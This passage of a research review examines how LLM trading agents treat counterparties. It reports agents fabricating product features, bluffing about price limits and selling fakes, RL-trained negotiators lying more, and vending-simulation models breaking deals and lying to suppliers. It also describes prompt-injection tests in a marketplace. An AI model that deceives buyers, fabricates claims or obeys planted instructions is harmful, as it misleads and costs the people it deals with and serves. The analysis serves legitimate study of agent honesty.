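Better rules affected people much more than GPT-5.1. When consumers could verify treatments and recognise experts, human undertreatment fell to 36%, while GPT-5.1's default experts still undertreated in 99% of cases. When consumers could recognise experts but not verify treatments, the default experts' rate fell to 87%, so reputation influenced the model a little.

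Consumers' income is a less reliable guide because it also depends on how many of their problems happen to be big. When experts were told to pursue their own payoff, consumers as a group earned $160 over 16 rounds if they could not recognise the experts, but only $55 if they could. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. The published averages imply that about 31% of the problems brought to experts were big in the first case, and about 52% in the second. These experts never solved a big problem, so much of the difference in income could be due to an unlucky draw of problems rather than to reputation.

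### Ratings and warrants

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary products, whose quality the buyer discovers after paying. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition five times. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could choose only what to make and how to describe it.

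| What the seller makes and advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

For a single item, passing off low quality as high earns the seller $2 more than an honest high-quality sale and costs the buyer $8, so a w of 0.25 would be enough to prevent it. But low-quality goods are cheaper to make, and each seller had only $18 per round to spend on production. A seller could make nine low-quality items and sell them as high-quality, earning $54 while buyers lost $36. Or it could make four high-quality items and one low-quality item and label them honestly, earning $17 while buyers gained $17. Over a whole round, a seller would therefore need a w of about 0.7 to prefer honesty.

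Lei and colleagues told each seller that its sole objective was to maximise total profit. Buyers could rate purchases, but they had so much money that every listed item sold, so a bad rating never cost a seller anything. A selfish seller who understood this would have cheated on every item. In fact, an average run had 45.8 deceptive sales out of 357, or about 13%. (Lei and colleagues' separate results on sellers' intentions put deceptive listings at 26%.)

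The sellers may not have been holding back for the buyers' sake. They read in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some of their products might not sell, so any seller who believed this had a selfish reason to protect its rating. The sellers were also poor at making money. Together they earned $1,234 per run, when cheating all the time would have earned them $5,400, and many did not use their whole production budget.

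In a second version of the market, a seller could attach a warrant to a claim of high quality, staking $8 on its truth. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the warrant, and the seller then lost the stake, for a net loss of $2. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total. Sellers' profits rose to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

Fear of losing the stake is only a partial explanation, because warrants were voluntary. A dishonest seller could sell a fake without a warrant and keep the full $6. Perhaps sellers expected buyers to avoid products without a warrant, though those products sold too. The prompt's long explanation of penalties may also have drawn the sellers' attention to honesty, much as Fish and colleagues' sentence about undercutting drew their agents' attention to sales.

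The researchers also interviewed the sellers during the ratings-only market, and every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round to maximise profit. The question was leading, because the researchers told each seller that its reputation was about to be deleted and offered a choice between maximising profit and remaining honest. They also did not ask whether the seller would lie about the product, and selling low-quality goods under an accurate label is honest.

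To test the effect of economic pressure, Lei and colleagues posted one of three messages to the sellers at the start of a run. One announced higher platform fees, another warned that rivals had cut prices, and the third said a loan payment of $8,400 was due in a week and the account held only $2,100.

| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales, ratings only | Deceptive sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
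| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Sellers cheated less in the runs with these pressure messages, but only in those runs could they also write to one another, and either change could have reduced the cheating. Comparisons within a row are safer, and there the warrants clearly helped except in the price war. Even these comparisons are based on five runs each, with large differences between runs.

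### Merchants who invent product features

A seller may also have to write its own description instead of choosing from true and false options. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real products from a catalogue of almost 800,000. For each product, a merchant agent received some of the true features and rivals' listings, then wrote a listing to which it could add claims of its own. The researchers counted an added claim as fabricated if the full catalogue record did not support it, so claiming a real feature that they had hidden from the agent did not count as fabrication.

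The models tested were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them recent. The merchant's original honesty instruction was to include a feature only if the product had it. Under competitive pressure, the merchants still fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added.

Yang and colleagues then tried five other wordings of the honesty instruction: a polite request, a strict prohibition, an appeal to the merchant's integrity, a checklist, and a warning about consequences. To apply one kind of pressure, they told the merchant that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Under that pressure, the fabrication rate was 43% to 93% with an honesty instruction, depending on the model and wording, and 82% to 99% without one.

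Only the warning made a large difference, and only for two of the models. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, while Gemma stayed at 81% and Llama at 72%. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to the warning's mention of a penalty, but the warning was also the only wording that said false claims mislead buyers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from concern for buyers. A version that mentioned the buyers without the penalty would have helped to separate the two explanations.

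The prompt required these merchants both to match everything their rivals advertised and to list only true features, so they had to break one instruction or the other. A second kind of pressure included the line "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably take to cover the honesty instruction. The results show that these models often follow a demand to win over a request for honesty, but they are weak evidence of how the models describe products without that pressure.

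*Trilemma* (2026) found something similar in agents that represent employees. One sentence asking for honesty was not enough to settle a conflict between the employee's goal and the truth. Some agents first recognised that a claim would contradict what they knew, then persuaded themselves that it was a defensible way to frame the facts.

A false claim can also be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore first checks, in 112 customer-service cases, that the agent knows the truth, such as a customer's right to a refund. Yang and colleagues did not check what a merchant believed about each feature. But their merchants knew which features they had been given, so adding others broke the honesty instruction even when the merchant guessed that they were true.

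### Does a penalty make merchants honest?

The second half of the experiment tested penalties. Buyers who felt misled could complain, and complaints above a normal background level lowered the merchant's star rating and sales. The platform had no information about which claims were false. Over six rounds, the researchers compared merchants who faced this penalty with merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote.

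The penalty alone hardly changed the amount of fabrication. Merchants kept inventing features even after seeing their ratings and sales fall. A short note sent after a fall did reduce fabrication. It told the merchant that its last change was hurting it and that it should "Reverse that specific change this round." A longer version stayed in the prompt and told merchants not to bring the change back. With this version, the fabricated share of added claims fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A neutral note about reviewing the listing, sent at the same times, had no effect.

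Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty because merchants that lost nothing by lying continued to lie. But those merchants also never received the note, so obedience explains the result at least as well. The note told merchants exactly what to do, and a merchant that followed it would remove whatever it had most recently made up without considering sales or honesty.

The merchants' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. Merchants given the note blamed a fall in rating or sales on their own claims in 62% to 80% of their explanations, but they had just read in the note that their own change was to blame. In another test, merchants read in every round's prompt that unsupported claims leave buyers dissatisfied and reduce sales. They often repeated this reasoning when their ratings fell, but fabrication stayed near 50%. Explaining the harm to both buyers and merchants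 therefore did less to reduce fabrication than a plain instruction to undo the last change.

Buyers do little to discourage such claims. Offered the same product with and without invented features, language-model buyers chose the padded listing at least 80% of the time. This is not foolish if they have no way to check, but buyers also neglect useful warnings. In a simulated used-car market, *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the ratings of fraudulent ones fell to about half of the maximum, and buyers still failed to use the difference consistently. (The researchers had set up the fraudulent sellers to deceive, so their lies reveal nothing about the model's own inclinations.)

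### Bluffing over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied lies about price limits. Their agents haggled over ten cheap groceries and household items, such as rice, salt and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and an offer, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid met the ask. Sometimes both agents knew the other's price limit, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did.

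Five models each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 read the messages and scored them from 0 to 4 for honesty and credulity. For honesty, 0 meant telling an outright lie about one's limit, 1 meant making a misleading claim, and 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading. For credulity, 2 meant judging the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. The table covers negotiations in which only one side knew both limits.

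| Model | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's share of surplus | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
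| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The informed agents were misleading, and their counterparties were slightly too trusting. Yet the informed side got less than half of the surplus with every model, although theory predicts that it should get most. Knowing the other side's limit had helped agents in the sealed auctions of *Who Should Know What?*, where they had only one attempt.

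Miceli-Barone and colleagues think an informed seller settles for 29% of the surplus because the uninformed side opens with a more extreme offer and draws the price towards it. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay at most $2.64 has little reason to ask for $3.20, while one who doesn't know may well start there and concede slowly. Generosity seems less likely, even though the informed seller knows how much the buyer is gaining, because it would be strange for an agent to mislead the buyer to get a better price and then give the money away out of kindness.

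In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit was $1.32 told the buyer "I can't go below $2.30", and they traded at $2.30. The seller lied about its bargaining position, not about the bread. Human hagglers often bluff this way, and the buyer still paid less than its limit of $2.64.

Like other haggling over a single sale, such bluffs can show at most that a seller lacks very strong concern for the buyer. A seller who bluffs about its costs could still refuse to sell mouldy bread. The scores are better evidence that the models had no firm rule against misleading people, at least in a negotiation. The general instructions didn't tell them to deceive, although some personas mentioned making a modest profit.

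### Training for better deals

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain. The model tries many negotiations, and the training program strengthens whatever behavior earned a higher reward. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The researchers used two training methods and compared each trained model with the original on the same negotiations.

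In negotiations where only the seller knew both sides' price limits, training only the seller raised the average price by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with the other. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points, respectively. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the most the buyer could pay without losing money. Training the buyer instead lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus and lowered the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35 points.

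The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. When two trained copies met, the outcome usually favoured the seller, and they made fewer deals than the original model did, although playing both roles might have taught the model to compromise. In one negotiation over salt, the trained seller wrote that it was looking for "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The buyer's limit was $6.17, and they traded at $6.50. Buyers who paid more than their limit were also making a serious mistake, since they were free to refuse.

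*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar drift in models trained to win sales. In one example, the original model did not mention what a product was made of, but a trained version said it was silicone, which was not in the product description. In both experiments, rewarding results was enough to increase lying, even though the researchers did not reward lying itself.

### Concern, rules or fear of penalties?

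If concern for buyers made sellers honest, they should cheat least where a small gain to them does great harm to the buyer, but the experiments don't show this pattern. GPT-5.1's default experts cheated visiting consumers even though a w of about 0.14 would have been enough to stop them. GPT-4o's sellers were honest in most of their sales, although honesty over a whole round required a w of about 0.7 or some selfish reason. The models and prompts differ too much for this comparison to be decisive, and nobody has varied the harm to the buyer within one of these markets while keeping the seller's gain the same.

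Fear of penalties explains some of the honesty, but the sellers seem to have responded more to descriptions of penalties in the prompt than to penalties they experienced. Losing ratings and sales barely changed how Yang and colleagues' merchants behaved, and in Erlei and Meub's market, experts were only a little more honest when buyers could recognise them. Written descriptions of a penalty had more effect, including those of the warrants that a cheat could have avoided.

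Instructions are the explanation that best fits the evidence. Replacing a blank objective with one sentence about fairness reduced undertreatment from nearly 100% to 2%, with the same model and the same opportunities to cheat. An expert that is honest for this reason is following the user's wishes, and it cheats when the user asks for profit. The models didn't treat honesty as a fixed rule either, since Yang and colleagues' merchants often broke an explicit honesty rule when they were also instructed to win.

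The default experts remain the most troubling case, because they had neither a profit goal nor a principal to serve, so loyalty cannot excuse their cheating. They may have been indifferent to the consumers, or playing a typical participant in an economics experiment, as their prompt invited them to do.

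## Who gains when agents trade for users in larger marketplaces?

Users with more capable agents usually get better deals, and many of the losses in these marketplaces come from agents' mistakes. Gains and losses are therefore a poor guide to how an agent regards its counterparty, since they may only reflect how skilled the agent is. The auctions and pricing games had the same problem, but it is worse here because agents must also search, compare offers, remember what they have promised and protect their users' private details.

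### Ordering from 300 restaurants

In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues gave each simulated customer a request for one to three items and one or two features, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. (In a second set of markets, the customers wanted contractors instead of meals.) The customer's agent had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

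U = V · F − P

Bansal and colleagues measure a customer's gain as the value of the order minus the price paid. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the requested items, and an order that misses any requirement is worth nothing. If the items cost $11 on average, a customer whose order meets every requirement gains $11 by paying $11, or $13 by paying $9. A customer who asked for live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

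This score doesn't count what businesses gain or lose, so talking a restaurant down from $11 to $9 counts as a gain of $2. An agent's mistake can also look like generosity, because a restaurant that fills an unsuitable order still gets paid. One weak model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought far too much without comparing anything, which benefited the restaurants but wasn't generosity.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest business selling the right items and ignored the other requirements.

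When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its customers were no better off.

Part of the trouble was that assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers most, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a long list of businesses talks to more unsuitable ones, so an early proposal is more likely to be bad.

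When assistants accept the first proposal they receive, the businesses that reply fastest gain. A restaurant with a better or cheaper meal gets nothing if its proposal arrives second. An assistant with some regard for businesses would have no reason to favour the quickest, though the winning restaurant may find one that accepts at once pleasantly undemanding. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes, since the assistants had no goal that conflicted with their customers'.

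The researchers also planted false content in some businesses' descriptions, including invented awards, invented crowds of happy customers, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and fake official instructions (known as prompt injection) to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the most alarming fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were easy to fool, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used fake instructions. An assistant that is fooled harms both its user and the honest businesses. Since the researchers wrote the lies, these tests measure how well models defend their users, not how honest the models are.

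### A month in a second-hand market

The agents in BazaarBench could themselves cheat. Wang and colleagues ran three simulated second-hand markets for 30 days. A single model controlled all 100 agents in each market: GPT-5.5 in one, GPT-5.4 mini in another and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the third. Every agent traded for an invented user whose goods came from real eBay listings. The researchers then copied each market at day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, 20 agents used the model under test and the other 80 kept their original model.

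In each run, the 20 agents received one of three levels of instructions. At the first level, ordinary instructions told them to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. The second level added targets of three sales in five days and two purchases in three days. The third added instructions to take money from other traders, for example by advertising goods the agent did not own. Testing five models in three markets at all three levels took 45 runs.

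The table compares ordinary instructions with instructions to exploit. The first two columns of figures give the share of tested sellers' agreed deals that went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The last two count how often sellers considered overstating an item's condition in their written reasoning, and how often they tried it.

| Model | Bad deals, ordinary | Bad deals, told to exploit | Overstatements considered / tried, ordinary | Overstatements considered / tried, told to exploit |
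|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% | 9 / 4 | 8 / 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% | 72 / 2 | 1,025 / 677 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% | 47 / 2 | 43 / 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% | 22 / 0 | 282 / 102 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% | 2 / 1 | 424 / 272 |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition 72 times but tried it only twice. When instructed to exploit, it tried 677 times, so its earlier restraint must have depended heavily on its instructions.

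GPT-5.5's behavior hardly changed. It may have had some regard for buyers, but it may also have been following the ordinary honesty rules, which were still in its prompt, or refusing a request it had learned to refuse. GPT-5.4 mini's share of bad deals hardly changed either, but kindness is a much less likely explanation there, since the model tried to list 22 items it did not own at each of the two levels.

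Under ordinary instructions, the tested agents tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times, but they tried to promise one item to several buyers 71 times, and all five models did so. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a seller that forgets the first promise may make a second without meaning to deceive anyone. In the 30-day market run by GPT-5.4 mini, sellers tried to list 225 items they did not own, but they considered doing so in their written reasoning only 47 times. Most of these listings look like poor record-keeping, though the written reasoning may leave out some of the sellers' intentions.

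The agents harmed their own users even more often. Under ordinary instructions, they made 1,011 attempts that Wang and colleagues classed as privacy failures, such as sending a photo without the privacy option, sharing a phone number or asking to deal off the platform. They also tried 188 times to confirm a deal too early, for instance before delivery was due. A buyer's agent that confirms early gives up its user's chance to object. Agents this careless with their own users will sometimes harm strangers too, without any ill will.

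Sales targets increased the number of double promises from 71 to 107, with a rise for every model. The agents also agreed to about a third more deals, so double promises per 100 deals rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6. Much of the increase may therefore have come from agents making more deals with the same carelessness. Whatever the cause, the share of the tested agents' completed purchases affected by a seller's false or conflicting promise rose from 14% to 19%.

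Users' average simulated earnings rose from $20 a week when their agents had ordinary instructions to $33 when the agents were told to exploit others. Most of the increase came from selling goods that the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues recalculated these figures on the assumption that a buyer who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse to pay. Almost all of the gain disappeared, with averages of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit. The profit from exploitation in such a market depends more on what buyers can check than on how hard sellers try to exploit them.

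### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's Project Deal tested whether a stronger agent gets its user a better deal when the goods are real. Agents traded for 69 employees in four parallel markets, but only the 186 deals in one market were carried out. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

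The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. People's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent treated them well.

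In Project Deal, the buyer of Haiku's bike was $27 better off than the buyer of Opus's, and Haiku also paid other people more when it was buying. It seems to have conceded because it haggles badly rather than out of consideration for others. In Lee's pricing experiment, the same model, Haiku 4.5, captured a larger share of the extra monopoly profit than any other model tested.

### Losing money by mistake

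An agent can be harmless to its rivals simply because it is incompetent. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models bid for stock and sold it to shoppers. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most, while Qwen3 30B earned nothing because it never made a valid bid. Its failure left more stock for the other models, but that is little evidence of generosity.

Supply contracts are a less obvious case. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a seller with costs of $30 per unit bargain with a shop that resold the goods for $60. Only the shop knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu instructed both agents to maximise their own payoff and never accept a loss.

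The shop's calculation is easy to get wrong. Suppose demand averages 80 units and typically varies by 10, and the shop orders 80. Some units will go unsold when demand is low, but the shop cannot sell more than 80 when demand is high. It should therefore expect to sell about 76 units for $4,560. A buyer agent that overlooks this limit expects $4,800 in sales and may agree to pay $4,700 for the order. The shop loses about $140 on average, and the seller earns $2,300.

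The payoffs alone could not show that this was a mistake, because a buyer with a w of about 0.06 would prefer the contract to no deal, giving up $140 so that the seller gains $2,300. The pattern across models and roles is more informative. When each model negotiated against a copy of itself, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, 0.6% of the middle group's and none of the strongest models'. In 109 of these 138 cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. In the other 29, the loss fell on the seller, who only had to check that it was getting at least $30 per unit.

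Almost all the losses came from the two models without built-in step-by-step reasoning. One side took a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Miscalculation explains these losses much better than kindness does, because they were most common in the models that calculate worst and in the role with the harder calculation.

### Giving way as a seller but not as a buyer

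Stronger models avoided losses but divided the surplus very differently. The next table gives the buyer's share when both sides used the same model.

| Company | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 91% | 67% | 53% |

When Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, was both buyer and seller, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. This could mean that Qwen3-Max is a generous seller, a hard-bargaining buyer, or both. Separating its behavior in the two roles requires its results against other companies' models.

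| Model, facing the other two | Its share as buyer | Its share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max conceded mainly as a seller. Concern for its counterparties should also have made it generous as a buyer, but it took a larger share in that role than GPT-5.2 did. When Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2, the pair realised only 91.9% of the possible surplus, compared with more than 98% when GPT-5.2 or Gemini sold to Qwen3-Max. Concern for the buyer could explain accepting a low price, but not agreeing on a quantity that leaves less for both sides. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, as a seller, passively answered offers by adding a margin to its costs, while Gemini opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus.

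When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same company, it took more than half of the surplus in either role, about 65% as the seller and 52% as the buyer. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5 mini when the roles were reversed, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer. Both models had the same instruction to maximise their own payoff, so the difference more likely reflects skill than how much each cared about the other side.

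One result does look a little like fairness, because agents from all nine models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. The prompts told both agents how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay, and in theory the more patient side should get most of the surplus. Buyers got 40% when the seller was much more patient, compared with about 13% in theory, and 71% when the buyer was much more patient, compared with about 91% in theory. Inequity aversion could explain this, but so could a failure to make full use of the patience figures. The agents' own words don't show which explanation is right, because some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own gain.

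### The house that always sells for $225,000

If an agent settles on the same price whatever the circumstances, the other side's gain depends on what that price is. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four smaller OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so there was $10,000 to divide. Human negotiators given the same limits typically settled on $230,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled on $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000.

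A seller that knowingly handed over all $10,000, when the buyer would have paid more, would need a w of at least one. But the buyer was the same model, and it showed no sign of such concern for the seller. Sellers also often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, which gave buyers little reason to offer more.

Shah and colleagues then varied which side was under pressure to make a deal and which had good alternatives. When the models also had a description of the house and recent sale prices nearby, GPT-4o mini typically settled on $225,000 whether the buyer was strong, the buyer was weak or the seller was weak. GPT-4.1 nano settled on $235,000 in the same three situations. It is more plausible that each model tended toward a particular number than that GPT-4o mini was generous as a seller and GPT-4.1 nano was generous as a buyer. The published buyer prompts named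 $225,000 as the target price, which may explain GPT-4o mini's result.

Informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* also settled for less than theory predicts while misleading the other side. An agent can therefore have quite ruthless intentions and still get only a small share of the surplus.

### Winning with and without lies

Success is just as hard to interpret, because an agent can win by cheating or by running a good business. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competition run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, models operate rival vending machines for a simulated year and deal with suppliers and customers. Each model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 won a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, finishing with an average balance of $11,182.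 *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* lists some of its methods, which included breaking 11 agreements with rivals, telling suppliers about better offers that did not exist, and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

An agent can benefit customers by betraying its rivals. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the other agents to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Its customers paid a cent less than if it had kept its word. Opus 5 also secretly undercut prices it had agreed to. Both models were trying to take sales from their rivals, not acting out of concern for customers.

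In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs' results, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but it is still a useful counterexample to the idea that an agent with a high balance must have treated others callously. GPT-5.5 may have behaved well only because it was good for business.

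Two models can refuse the same misconduct for different stated reasons. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a plan to raise prices together with a rival, saying it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also rejected collusion, but wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Either refusal would have spared customers the higher prices. But if Opus 4.8 meant what it wrote, it might well have joined the plan had it been sure that nobody would punish it.

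## How much of the behaviour comes from the role prompt?

Much of the behaviour comes from the role prompt when the prompt sets the agent's goal. One sentence about fairness or profit can make the same model generous or ruthless. Instructions about manner, such as bargaining hard or being friendly, have had little measurable effect. Most agents in these markets were told to make money, so it is hard to know how they would have treated their counterparties without that instruction.

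### What the agents read

The table compares the prompts from four markets. Agrawal and colleagues wrote the one for the metal market, Struski and colleagues the one for the 22 traders, and Erlei and Meub the one for the default experts. The sealed auction comes from *Who Should Know What?*.

| Market | Who the agent is | What it should pursue | Advice on how to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal market | "an expert negotiator", its company's only representative | "maximum profitability" for the company | Balance high margins against closing trades; plan with game theory and market economics |
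| 22 traders | A buyer or a seller | The best possible price and the largest profit | None |
| Sealed auction | A numbered buyer or seller | Its own expected payoff | None |
| Default experts | A participant in an experiment | Left blank | "Do not break character"; find a strategy and plan ahead |

The metal market's prompt puts the most pressure on the agent, but it is also the only one with a warning that high margins can lose trades. That warning did not help much. By the rough count given earlier, GPT-4.1 sellers that could exchange messages made only about 43 of 150 possible trades. Struski and colleagues gave their agents no such warning, but that is probably not the main reason GPT-5.4's traders held out for too long.

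Struski and colleagues' symmetric market also isolates the effect of the role unusually well, because the buyers' and sellers' prompts differed only in words such as "lowest" and "highest". Those words must have been why GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted the other side's price when the gap was still about 25 cents on average, while its sellers mostly waited until the gap had closed.

Researchers have a good reason to include a profit goal. In laboratory markets with people, experimenters pay traders according to their profits, so they know roughly what the traders want and can test the market's rules. Language models can't be paid, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, suggest that the feasible substitute is to instruct them to maximise a hypothetical payoff.

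Telling a model to maximise its profit is more restrictive than paying a student according to profit. The student can give up some of the money to help someone else without disobeying anyone, but the model would be breaking its instructions. An experiment that fixes the traders' preferences in advance is also poorly suited to finding out what they are.

### Three personas for one model

The 2023 draft of Horton and colleagues' paper contains an early test of such instructions, using sharing games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people. In these games, one player chooses between two ways of paying both. In one game, the chooser gets 400 either way, and the other player gets either 400 or 750. A chooser with any positive w would prefer to give the other player 750, yet 31% of the people chose 400 each.

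Horton gave GPT-3 these games with no persona and with three personas that cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The most capable version of GPT-3 changed its choices to match the persona, and with no persona it chose the larger total payoff. The less capable versions typically made the same choice whatever the persona, so ignoring a role was at that time a sign of low capability rather than firm principles.

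The current version of the paper repeats the games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. With no persona, Llama leaned towards its own payoff and the others towards the larger total. With a persona, all four followed it almost perfectly. A single sentence was enough to move a model's w between zero, where an agent is purely self-interested, and one, where it cares only about the total.

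A model that follows the fairness persona more closely can leave every player worse off. In one game, the chooser either takes 200 while the other player gets 800, or leaves both with nothing. All the human players chose the first option. An agent that cares only about fairness should choose the second, because it splits the money equally. Horton and colleagues list DeepSeek and Llama among the few failures to follow a persona because they did not choose the second option.

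Horton and colleagues then mixed the personas to imitate people. For GPT-4o, the mixture that matched people best was 37% agents who cared about the total, 10% who cared about fairness and 53% who cared about themselves. In a new set of games, such mixtures had about half the prediction error of models without personas (mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182). This is useful for simulating people, but it is weak evidence of what the model itself prefers, because the researchers supplied the preferences.

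Erlei and Meub based their objective prompts on Horton's personas. In their market with prices, changing the prompt moved agents from near-universal cheating to near-universal honesty, which is the same effect Horton's personas had.

### Selfish and unselfish players

Trust games are closer to trade, because one player has to rely on the other to return something. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) in these games between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the amount triples, and the receiver chooses how much to return.

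In a single round, the receiver loses one point for each point returned and the sender gains one, so a receiver would return points only with a w of at least one or a dislike of being ahead. If the sender passes on 4 points, the receiver has 24, and returning a third of them leaves both players with 16. If the sender passes on all 12, the receiver has to return half for an equal split.

Each model played with no persona, with a selfish persona and with an unselfish persona. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 82 women. Ou and colleagues classed about 30% of them as selfish and about 30% as unselfish, based on how much they gave away in a separate dictator game. The table shows the approximate share of available points that receivers returned in the one-round game.

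| Receiver | Selfish | No persona, or all people | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 17% | 20% |
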